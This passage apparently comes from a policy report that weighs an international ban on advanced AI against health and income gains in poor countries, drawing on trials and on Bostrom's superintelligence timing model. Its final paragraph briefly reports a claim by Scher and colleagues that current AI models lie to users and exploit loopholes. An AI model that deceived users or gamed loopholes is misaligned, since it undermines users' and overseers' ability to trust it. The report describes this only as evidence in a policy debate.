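All three trials with clinicians took place in lower-middle-income countries, and the two in clinics involved private providers in large cities. The poorest places might gain more because their care is worse, or less because they lack the computers, laboratories and medicines that a clinician needs to act on good advice.

### Would a newer model help more?

Clinicians in all three trials used a general model that already existed, so a ban that began today would not have stopped the trials, but a ban in 2022 would have stopped all three. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. OpenAI did not build GPT-4o for Kenyan clinics, and Penda adapted it mainly by writing instructions and examples. Critics of a ban can fairly expect the next general models to bring more of these unplanned uses. Penda could also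 switch to a better model as soon as it came out, because AI Consult works with any general model.

Some of that improvement has already happened. According to OpenAI, scores on HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model called o3. Companies have released stronger models since, and a ban that covered only training would leave them in use. The trials therefore probably understate what clinics could do with the AI they would keep under such a ban.

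Korom and colleagues think that model quality is no longer the main obstacle. In 2019 and 2020 Penda used a simpler system, with no AI model, that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, it raised adherence to those guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. Penda's first AI assistant required clinicians to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. For the later version, Penda considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A ban would not prevent improvements of this kind.

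The Kano study gives some support to the opposite view. When Abaluck and colleagues gave GPT-4 the symptoms that the doctors had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Poor information from the health worker was therefore only part of the problem. GPT-4's own advice often disagreed with the doctor's, and a more capable model might do better.

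### Drugs and vaccines for diseases of poverty

Companies have little reason to develop medicines for people who cannot pay much for them, so cheaper research would help with diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. Narrow AI has already made parts of that research cheaper. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helped a group at Oxford work out the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein the malaria parasite needs to develop in mosquitoes. A vaccine aimed at it could stop mosquitoes from passing the parasite on. DeepMind trained the 2021 version of AlphaFold in about eleven days on 128 processor cores. That took fewer than 10²² operations, too few to require reporting under MIRI's draft, which also leaves room for medical research.

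In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a much smaller program on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against a common bacterium. They then used it to search about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates and found halicin, which killed tuberculosis bacteria in the laboratory and worked against other resistant infections in mice. Narrow AI also helps with diagnosis. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has advised that health services may use software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over.

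Scientists use these programs to answer questions they have already chosen. They still have to decide which protein to target, make the molecule, work out why it fails and try again. General AI might do much of this work, including for diseases that too few scientists study. Narrow AI can't easily fill that gap, because there are too few people who can run a whole research project.

Even if AI found new drugs quickly, testing them in patients would take years. Ganaplacide, part of a new malaria treatment, belongs to a family of molecules that Novartis chemists described in 2011, and results from the decisive trial of the combination did not come until late 2025. A program that found the molecule overnight would have shortened only the beginning of that process. A far more capable system might also predict which candidates would fail and so shorten the testing, but nobody can say by how much.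 The argument that a ban would forgo large medical gains rests mostly on this possibility and on more distant ones, such as superintelligence helping people live longer.

### Malaria and the problem of delivery

Many poor people die because they do not get treatments that already exist. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95 per cent of the deaths were in WHO's African region, and most of those who died were children under five. Insecticide-treated nets prevent many infections, as do medicines given in the rainy season, which reached 54 million children in 2024, up from about 0.2 million in 2012. There are also two vaccines, which 25 countries were rolling out by April 2026 to protect 10 million children a year, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). WHO estimates that wider use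 of newer tools such as vaccines and better nets helped prevent a million deaths in 2024.

Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, $5.4 billion short of the $9.3 billion target for 2025. Recent aid cuts have disrupted health services and raised the risk that clinics run out of supplies. A WHO official in Kenya said in October 2026 that Africa was off track on its goals for both malaria cases and deaths, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026). A ban on general AI would not reduce malaria funding or take away any nets or vaccines. Anyone who opposes a ban for the sake of children with malaria should be at least as troubled by the funding gap.

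But invention matters too, because existing malaria tools are becoming less effective, and even a country that delivered them perfectly would need new ones. WHO reports confirmed or suspected resistance to malaria drugs in at least eight African countries, and mosquitoes in 48 countries resist the main insecticide used on nets. Some malaria parasites have lost the gene that lets common rapid tests detect them.

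Opponents of a ban can also reply that AI might help deliver health care. A health ministry has to forecast demand for medicines, schedule campaigns, find children who missed a dose and train its staff, and general AI could do much of this mental work cheaply. AI could also reach health workers who have no computer. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a toll-free phone line through which community health workers ask an AI model about diagnosis and treatment. The trial uses existing models, so a ban would not affect it.

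This reply is stronger on staff and management than on money. Cheaper planning would stretch a small budget, but it would not make the nets cheaper, and people would still have to carry them to villages and give the injections. Penda's officers often set aside sound advice, and a ministry could also set aside a sound plan. General AI might make poor countries rich enough to pay for everything themselves, but that depends on how much growth it brings and who benefits.

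### Which health gains a ban would keep, delay or forgo

The answer depends on whether governments prohibit only superintelligence or also cap training as tightly as MIRI's draft treaty would.

| Health gain | AI it needs | Prohibition of superintelligence only | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinions like Penda's | Existing general models | Kept | Kept |
| Reading X-rays, predicting protein shapes | Narrow AI | Kept | Kept |
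| More reliable advice for health workers | Better general models | Kept | Delayed, apart from better use of existing models |
| Research projects on neglected diseases run largely by AI | General AI | Kept, unless it requires superintelligence | Delayed |
| Medical advances beyond human ability | Perhaps superintelligence | Delayed | Delayed |

If a ban delayed better medical AI by decades, people who fell ill in the meantime would miss its benefits. If better AI would have prevented one in ten malaria deaths, and deaths otherwise stayed at their 2024 level, a ten-year halt would lead to 610,000 more deaths, most of them among young children. The trials so far don't show that AI can achieve anything like this, but they tested weaker models than the ones a halt would prevent. Governments that imposed a halt could save many of the same children by paying for the nets, medicines and vaccines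 that malaria programmes already know how to use.

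## AI tutors, business advice and weather forecasts: the income gains at stake

A ban could also cost poor countries income, if better AI would have helped children learn more or helped small firms and farms earn more. Existing models already produce some of the gains from AI in these areas and would produce more if more people used them. The rest need models more capable than any that companies have released. A ban that lets people keep running existing models would clearly take away only the gains that need more capable ones. Field experiments in schools, small businesses and villages give some idea of how large each part is.

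### Tutors in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce and fewer than two-thirds of students finish junior secondary school. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes. Researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini setting that mostly asks students questions and rarely gives them the answer. For eight weeks in late 2025, these classes used it in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. The other classes had their usual lessons.

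The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on a test that an outside firm set and marked. A gain of this size would move a middle-ranked student above 60 per cent of the group. The plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

Google equates the eight-week gain of 0.26 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a critique of earlier trials, cites a World Bank estimate that a whole school year in poorer countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. Dividing 0.26 by those figures gives Google's range, so the comparison depends as much on how little students learn in an ordinary year as on the tutor.

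Students who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation by which a student's first score exceeded the average. A student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started equally far below gained almost nothing, about 0.06.

Earlier trials in West Africa also found large average gains. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, as an English tutor in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. About half of the eligible students volunteered, and the researchers chose participants from them at random. Over six weeks the participants attended twelve 90-minute after-school sessions guided by teachers. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI.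 World Bank analysts have since reproduced the results from the data, according to the Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). But the comparison group had no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of 18 more hours of supervised study.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in Ghana that gave students a phone for one hour a week to practise maths over WhatsApp with an AI tutor, Rori. Among about 500 students, those with the tutor gained 0.36 standard deviations more than the rest. A quarter of the original group had left the study because they attended school irregularly, and they probably included some of the children who most needed help.

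American results are less impressive. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, found that an AI tutor on the Khan Academy website raised maths scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Students in Tennessee probably had more help to begin with. The length of the trials may matter too. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that students rushed to the Gemini lessons and asked insistently for more time, but this excitement might fade by a second year.

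How much students learn also depends on what they ask the AI to do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some of 211 American undergraduates use ordinary chatbots while studying a new topic. A week later, without AI, those who had asked it for explanations still did better than the comparison group, but the advantage had faded for those who had it write their essays. In Sierra Leone, Gemini offered a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its messages, so students there had little chance to let it do their work for them.

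None of these trials followed students into work. Better maths and English usually help people earn more, but any estimate of how much a few weeks of tutoring would raise wages is a guess.

### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured earnings directly in a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen half of the owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and the owners worked in trades such as selling food, farming and washing cars, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

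On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that firms doing badly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while firms doing well may have done over 15 per cent better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they acted on. Cutting prices, for instance, might bring one shop more customers and ruin another, so owners have to judge whether the advice suits their own business.

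When users must decide for themselves whether an AI's output is any good, the able ones benefit most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) calls this the judgement burden. In its study, experts removed that burden by checking AI-made study materials before a university class saw them, and the gains went mainly to the weakest students. The researchers did not assign the materials at random, and a classroom differs from a business, but the result suggests that an AI adviser might help struggling firms more if someone who knew the trade checked its advice.

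An older experiment in Kenya also suggests that local knowledge matters. Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2018), in *Mentors or Teachers?*, studied inexperienced women who ran tiny businesses in a slum, and paired some of them with successful owners from the same community. The mentored women's profits rose 20 per cent on average, though the effect faded as the pairs stopped meeting. A formal business class changed how women worked but did not raise their profits. GPT-4's advice in 2023 was probably closer to the class than to the mentoring. A more capable model would reason better about a stall's finances, but somebody would still have to tell it what the local wholesalers charge and which customers never pay.

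The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging about inequality. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, some of them with an AI assistant. Everyone did better with it, and less-educated people improved most. The difference between the tasks helps reconcile this with the Kenyan findings. Online participants only had to produce a written answer, so they could do well by using a good draft, whereas Kenyan owners had to choose one piece of advice from several and bear the consequences. Where many people work for themselves, as in much of Africa, the Kenyan trial is probably the better guide. Another trial of an AI adviser for entrepreneurs is under way in Kampala, according to its registration, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*.

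### Monsoon forecasts in India

Farmers who rely on rain have to decide when to sow before they know whether the rains have really begun. If a dry spell follows the first showers, the crop may fail. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages giving the probability that the monsoon would reach their area in each of the coming weeks.

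*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how these forecasts combine two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a simple statistical estimate of what a sensible farmer would already expect. For example, in one part of southern India the rains usually start before 26 June, so historical dates alone give only a 9 per cent chance that they will start in the week after it. A farmer who can see on 26 June that the rains haven't come should put the chance at 42 per cent.

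On some measures, this simple estimate did better than an AI model alone when forecasting several weeks ahead. The combined system did better than both. From 2000 to 2024, its error score for the coming week was about 15 per cent lower than the simple estimate's, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 it also forecast an unusual pause, in which the monsoon stalled for almost three weeks after arriving early in the south.

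It is less certain that the messages raised incomes. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31 to 52 per cent of farmers in government phone surveys in two states said they had changed their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers may have given the answers they thought the government wanted. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomized experiment in the state of Odisha, but all the farmers received texts and some also received phone calls. The experiment can therefore measure the added effect of the calls, but not the value of the forecast itself.

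Aitken and colleagues argue that even a perfect experiment could mislead if it measured only one season's profits. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely might buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less. If the rains then come on time, the farmer earns less that year but was still right to buy the seed. Aitken and colleagues therefore prefer to measure whether farmers change their decisions.

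The best evidence on living standards concerns an earlier forecast from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, which predicts the monsoon about 40 days ahead. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of it in 250 villages in the state of Telangana, with five farmers in each. A hundred villages received the forecast, a hundred received nothing and the other 50 were offered insurance. The forecast was for an average year, so farmers who had expected a late monsoon cultivated 21 per cent more land and those who had expected an early one cultivated 22 per cent less, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent, or about 93 cents a month on a base of $13.22. Profits followed no clear pattern, partly because floods hit many of the villages that July.

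Ninety-three cents a month is a small sum, but a forecast costs very little to send and could help people year after year. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that in May 2026 India's weather office launched its own AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival, covering 3,196 local blocks in 15 states and one union territory. The monsoon then came late. Even farmers who know the rain will be late can't water their fields without irrigation. In *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) blame weak local advice and a lack of irrigation for leaving small farmers exposed.

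These forecasts come from narrow AI. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that AI weather models need far less computing power than older physics-based ones, and that anyone can download several of the best. Poor countries need them badly, since some have had one-day forecasts less accurate than the seven-day forecasts of rich countries. A weather office could keep using and improving such models under every ban described so far.

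### From a trial to national income

A successful trial shows what happens when the practical problems are already solved. In Sierra Leone, each of the 12 schools had a monitor who charged the tablets before lessons and dealt with technical faults. A government that wanted the same result everywhere would need power and devices in every school, and a connection good enough to reach Google's data centres. It would also need teachers with time to prepare, because teachers in the trial had to write the opening prompts and fit each lesson to the curriculum. Google considers the teachers' contribution as important as Gemini's.

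If only one class in five could meet these conditions, and each gained 0.26 standard deviations, the average gain across the country would be about 0.05. That gain would also reach the economy slowly, because a 13-year-old may not start work for years and most of the workforce left school long ago. Employers would then have to offer jobs in which better maths was worth paying for.

Equipment alone is seldom enough. Contractor and Reyes cite earlier research in which computers and internet connections did not consistently improve students' results. Teachers in Sierra Leone also told Google that some students struggled to read and to use the devices. A child who reads slowly in English and speaks another language at home has to deal with both difficulties before starting on the maths.

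Firms and farms face different obstacles. A business owner may accept good advice but lack the money for more stock. Burlig and colleagues point out that farmers can't act on a forecast if they have no spare land, workers or credit. Gains can also look larger in a trial than they would be across a country. If a food stall earns 15 per cent more by winning customers from the stall next door, national income has not changed. If millions of farmers grow more because of a good forecast, the price of their crop may fall, which helps families who buy food but hurts those who sell it.

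AI can get around some of these obstacles. The Ghanaian tutor needed one phone for an hour a week, and India's forecasts went out as ordinary text messages in five languages. India's government also runs a voice chatbot that answers farmers' questions about benefit schemes, which helps people who can't read well. A ban on general AI would leave all of these services in place.

### Who gains

Most of the benefits went to people who already had some advantage. The strongest students gained most in Sierra Leone, as did the strongest firms in Kenya. The Nigerian programme took volunteers. None of the tutors helped children who had left school. The Indian surveys in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh drew on a government scheme that pays farmers who own land. The scheme excludes landless labourers, who are often poorer.

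The Telangana forecast is an exception. IGC, a development research centre, reports that farmers who started out less well off appear to have benefited most. One possible reason is that researchers chose a reliable forecast in advance, so farmers didn't have to sort good advice from bad. Another is that poor farmers had few other sources of weather information, since fewer than one in ten farmers in the area got any from the government.

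Which students an AI tutor helps matters for the fairness of a ban. A prioritarian would consider it less serious to lose a tutor that mainly helps a district's best students than one that helps those falling behind. But a good student in rural Sierra Leone is still poor by world standards, and a gain from tutoring may be worth more to that child than a far larger one would be to a student in London.

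### What a ban would take away

| Case | What existing models already deliver | What wider use could add | What only more capable models could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | Gains of 0.26 to 0.36 standard deviations in three African trials | Similar gains in more schools, given power, devices and prepared teachers | Perhaps tutors that work out why a weak student is stuck |
| Business advice | No average gain in Kenya, with weaker firms worse off | Newer models, and advice that local experts have checked | Perhaps AI that reliably runs much of a small firm |
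| Monsoon forecasts | Weekly forecasts for 38 million farmers | Forecasts for more countries, with calls as well as texts | Longer-range forecasts, which narrow AI could supply despite a ban |

The gains in the wider-use column are the most certain, and shortages of money and staff limit them more than technology does. A ban could still slow them, because AI prices would probably fall more slowly and Google could withdraw Gemini from schools that relied on it. A small model that worked offline on a cheap phone would help villages with poor connections. Developers could train one within the caps in MIRI's draft, though its limits on research might make the model worse than it would otherwise be.

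Better models alone may do little for the students who need the most help. Google sells AI and so has a reason to claim otherwise, but its researchers write that gains for these students "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities". They expect low motivation and weak reading skills to be the main barriers.

Critics of a ban can fairly reply that these trials, like the ones in clinics, tested models that companies have since surpassed. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, and the results can't show whether students learned faster afterwards.

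The largest income gains that critics have in mind would come from general AI that did the work of engineers, accountants or agronomists itself, in countries that have too few of them. These trials give little idea of how large those gains would be, because in all of them AI taught, advised or informed people who then did the work.

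## Nick Bostrom's timing model: would the poor gain from earlier superintelligence?

No field trial can show what a superintelligence would do for poor people, so weighing its benefits against its dangers requires assumptions. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a series of models on such assumptions. Bostrom, a philosopher, helped make human extinction by AI a subject of serious research, and he still regards it as a real danger. But he concludes that people alive today would often gain from developing superintelligence even at a high risk of extinction, and that giving priority to the worst off favors developing it sooner still. If he is right, the poor would lose the most from a long ban.

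Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die before long without surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but it may also give them many more years. Everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades, and about 170,000 people die every day. He therefore thinks it misleading to treat life without superintelligence as the safe option.

### Launch now or never

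The simplest model has only two options: launch a superintelligence now or never build one. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. If the launch goes well, he assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. A launch then raises life expectancy if

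(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, a person would have a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years, which averages out at 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise expect.

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. A person whose yearly risk of death stays at m lives another 1/m years on average, so they can expect q/m quality-adjusted years. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀, which rearranges to give the condition. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the limit on x is 97.1 per cent. If life afterwards were twice as good, it would be 98.6 per cent.

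The limit falls sharply if medicine achieves less. Bostrom calculates that if a successful launch adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also becomes twice as good. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. He also denied that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. The model shows only that launching raises expected lifespan at any risk below that level, and most people care about more than the average. Bostrom himself points out that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

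### What a delay gains and costs

Most campaigners want to build superintelligence eventually, or at least do not rule it out, so the choice between now and never is not the one they offer. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a launch today would have a probability p₀ of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that probability by the same proportion every year. If the launch happens after t years, the expected number of remaining years is

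E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years (1/m₁) a person can then expect to live. The rate at which the risk falls is r, about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year.

Each year of waiting gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch but makes the launch less risky. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table shows how long that takes.

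| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the error, and the corrected figure matches the formula. Waits are short when safety research goes very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. They are longest in between, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

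In the model, the best time to launch also comes while the danger is still considerable. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time is when the remaining risk of killing everybody is 19 per cent. Someone who values distant years of life less than near ones would wait longer, while someone who expects life to be much better after the launch would wait less.

Bostrom thinks it more realistic to divide the wait into two periods. The first ends when general AI exists, and the second is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. He expects the pause to be far more useful, since researchers could then test the real system and get its help with safety work. He assumes the risk would fall at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months of the pause, 25 per cent a year for the next twelve, and more slowly after that. If general AI were five years away and the risk stood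 at 50 per cent today, the best pause would last about 16 months. In most of his cases it lasts between a few months and a few years. He advises moving quickly to general AI and then slowing down.

That conflicts with the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would stop development before anyone reached general AI. The AI Futures Project's slowdown is closer to his view because it would also pause at roughly human level, though Bostrom would reach that level faster.

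### A permanent ban and a temporary one

The 97 per cent figure doesn't apply to a ban of ten or twenty years, because it compares launching superintelligence with never launching it. Bostrom's formula can be used to compare bans of different lengths. If a launch today carried a 20 per cent risk, and that risk fell by a tenth each year, launching now would give people an average of 1,120 further years of life. A ten-year ban would give about 1,020 years, even though 22 per cent of the people now alive would die before it ended. A 30-year ban would give about 680 years, and a permanent ban would give 40.

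On these assumptions, a decade's delay would reduce what people could expect by about 9 per cent, and a permanent ban would reduce it by 96 per cent. A critic who cites the 96 per cent figure against a proposed ten-year delay is exaggerating the loss.

Bostrom warns that a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks this danger is greatest with an international prohibition, because tight enforcement would leave no country where the work could continue. He also describes how officials could make a ban permanent without intending to. If they are neither very old nor very sick, they may prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may then feel the same. MIRI's draft would leave the decision to two governments, whose officials could generally wait longer than a sick farmer in Malawi.

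A ban that ends when a system passes agreed tests would avoid part of this problem. Bostrom models a similar approach, in which researchers test the system repeatedly, launch it if the results are reassuring and otherwise keep working. The average risk at launch in that model is still between 4 and 21 per cent, depending on how quickly safety improves. The signatories of the 2025 statement, who want a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, would presumably find even the lowest of those risks too high.

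### Why the poor might want an earlier date

The averages so far treat the world's population as a single person. Bostrom argues that the best date for superintelligence varies between people, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier one.

Part of his reason is that people whose lives are hard give up less if the launch goes wrong and gain more if it brings abundance. His tables include a case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and future years are discounted at 3 per cent. In that case, someone whose life would be no better after a successful launch should wait 11.3 years. The best wait is 6.7 years if life would be twice as good, and 4.1 years if it would be ten times as good. Someone living on two dollars a day could plausibly expect a bigger improvement than a well-paid engineer.

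The other part of his reason is that some people have less time left to live. A patient with advanced cancer will probably die during a five-year wait for a safer launch, while a healthy 20-year-old will probably live to see it.

Bostrom then adds prioritarianism, the view that a planner should give extra weight to the interests of the poor and sick. Since they want an earlier date, he argues, the best date for the world as a whole moves earlier too. He does not support this argument with a calculation.

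One objection is that the poor might on average prefer a later date than the rich, because poor countries have young populations and young people can wait longer. Bostrom replies that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. He says this gap narrows when you count the years that people of all ages have left, but doesn't close or reverse. He cites two demographic papers for this claim but gives no figures.

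Bostrom's own method of estimating remaining years of life suggests otherwise. According to United Nations estimates, life expectancy is about 64 in Kenya and 85 in Japan, while the median age is about 20 in Kenya and 49 in Japan. Subtracting median age from life expectancy, as Bostrom does for the world, leaves the typical Kenyan with 44 years and the typical Japanese person with 36. This crude method probably understates the Kenyan figure, since a 20-year-old has already survived the dangerous years of early childhood. If the risk of a launch falls by a tenth each year, his formula implies that the typical Kenyan should want to wait about a year and a half longer than the typical Japanese person.

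This weakens the claim that people in poor countries have less time left, but not the claim that they have less to lose. It also doesn't affect Bostrom's point about individuals. Within any country, poor people tend to die younger than rich ones, and a Kenyan with untreated heart failure has little reason to want superintelligence delayed.

The answer also depends on how one decides who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that age. This view gives extra weight to the interests of the many young people in poor countries who may not reach 70, and they have the most to lose from a launch that fails. It also reduces the benefit of a successful launch, because years beyond 70 add little. A 20-year-old Kenyan who would otherwise die at 64 gains only six years by reaching 70, and in the now-or-never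 model would accept a risk of no more than 12 per cent (1 − 44/50) if life were otherwise no better.

Bostrom rejects this view because people value extra years less when they are ill, lonely or in pain, and superintelligence might cure all of that. He may be right about what people would want if they could be young again at 90. But many people who feel strongly about child deaths in poor countries think a child has a stronger claim to reach adulthood than an old person has to reach 150. On that view, the case for hurrying is much weaker.

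### If the treatments do not reach everyone

All of Bostrom's models assume that everyone receives the new medicine once a launch succeeds. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but says such questions are outside the paper's scope. A reader posting as smith sfu ca objected that rich people might capture the therapies, some countries might be shut out, and treatments might spread slowly. In the reader's extreme case, only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and a launch would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about one in 80,000.

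Bostrom's condition is easy to extend to less extreme cases, although he does not do so himself. Suppose a poor person has a chance a of receiving the therapies and otherwise keeps the same 40 years. After a successful launch this person can expect 1,400a + 40(1 − a) years, or 40 + 1,360a. The launch is then worthwhile if

x < 1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360a)

The first two columns of results below use this condition and the same condition with a gain of only 20 years. The last column applies the waiting model to the 1,400-year case, with a risk that is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year.

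| Chance of receiving the therapies | Highest worthwhile risk, if they bring 1,400 years | Highest worthwhile risk, if they add 20 years | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% | 8 months |
| 10% | 77% | 5% | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% | 13.4 years |

Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of treatment should therefore want to wait 13 years, while a rich person who is sure of treatment should want to wait eight months. This reverses Bostrom's conclusion about who should be in a hurry, and the poor person's larger improvement in quality of life doesn't fully restore it. Even if life after treatment were ten times as good, a one-in-a-hundred chance would give a limit of 78 per cent, well below the rich person's 97.

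If the gain is only 20 years, the delays become much longer. A person certain to receive it should wait about 11 years. A person with a 10% chance should wait about 29, so a 30-year ban would be close to ideal for them. A permanent ban would still be worse than an eventual launch in all these cases, because the risk keeps falling.

Nobody knows how likely poor people would be to get the therapies. Millions still miss vaccines and malaria medicines that cost a few dollars, which suggests that the chance could be low for decades. A superintelligence might raise it by designing a cheap pill to replace a course of injections, or by running the clinics and supply chains itself. The calculation also assumes that people who miss the therapies are no better off than before, though cheaper food and energy could help them. However, it leaves out the possibility that a successful launch makes them worse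 off, because those who control the technology could do without their labour or rule over them. Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought this last danger more likely than Bostrom allows.

Still, the calculation shows that someone who argues for speed on behalf of the poor needs to establish both that superintelligence could cure poor people's diseases and that those people would have a good chance of getting the cure.

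### The cost of each year of delay

Matthew Barnett argues more directly against delay in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He thinks that faster medical progress and economic growth would help billions of people alive now, and that during a decade's delay nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die of disease and old age. That number is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years from all causes, including accidents and murders. The number AI could save would be lower still, because new treatments need time to reach patients.

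Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The arithmetic supports both judgements. In a population of 8.2 billion, one percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to about 82 million expected deaths, and a year of delay to at most 62 million. So a delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a point for each year it lasts. A ten-year ban would need to cut the risk by about 7.6 points. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent and expected ten years of research to remove most of it could reasonably support the ban.

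That threshold assumes AI would have prevented every death during the delay. If it would have prevented only one in ten, the reduction in risk that a ban must achieve falls below a tenth of a percentage point a year. Patchy delivery in poor countries therefore weakens Barnett's argument just as it weakens Bostrom's.

Barnett doubts that a delay would lower the risk at all, arguing that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that current AI models have improved in the same way. Barnett also considers extinction very unlikely and sees no evidence that the good behaviour of today's models is a pretence. Scher and colleagues, who report that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes, interpret the evidence differently. The comparison with aeroplanes is also limited, because investigators can learn from a crash,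 but nobody would be left to fix the next version if a superintelligence killed everyone.

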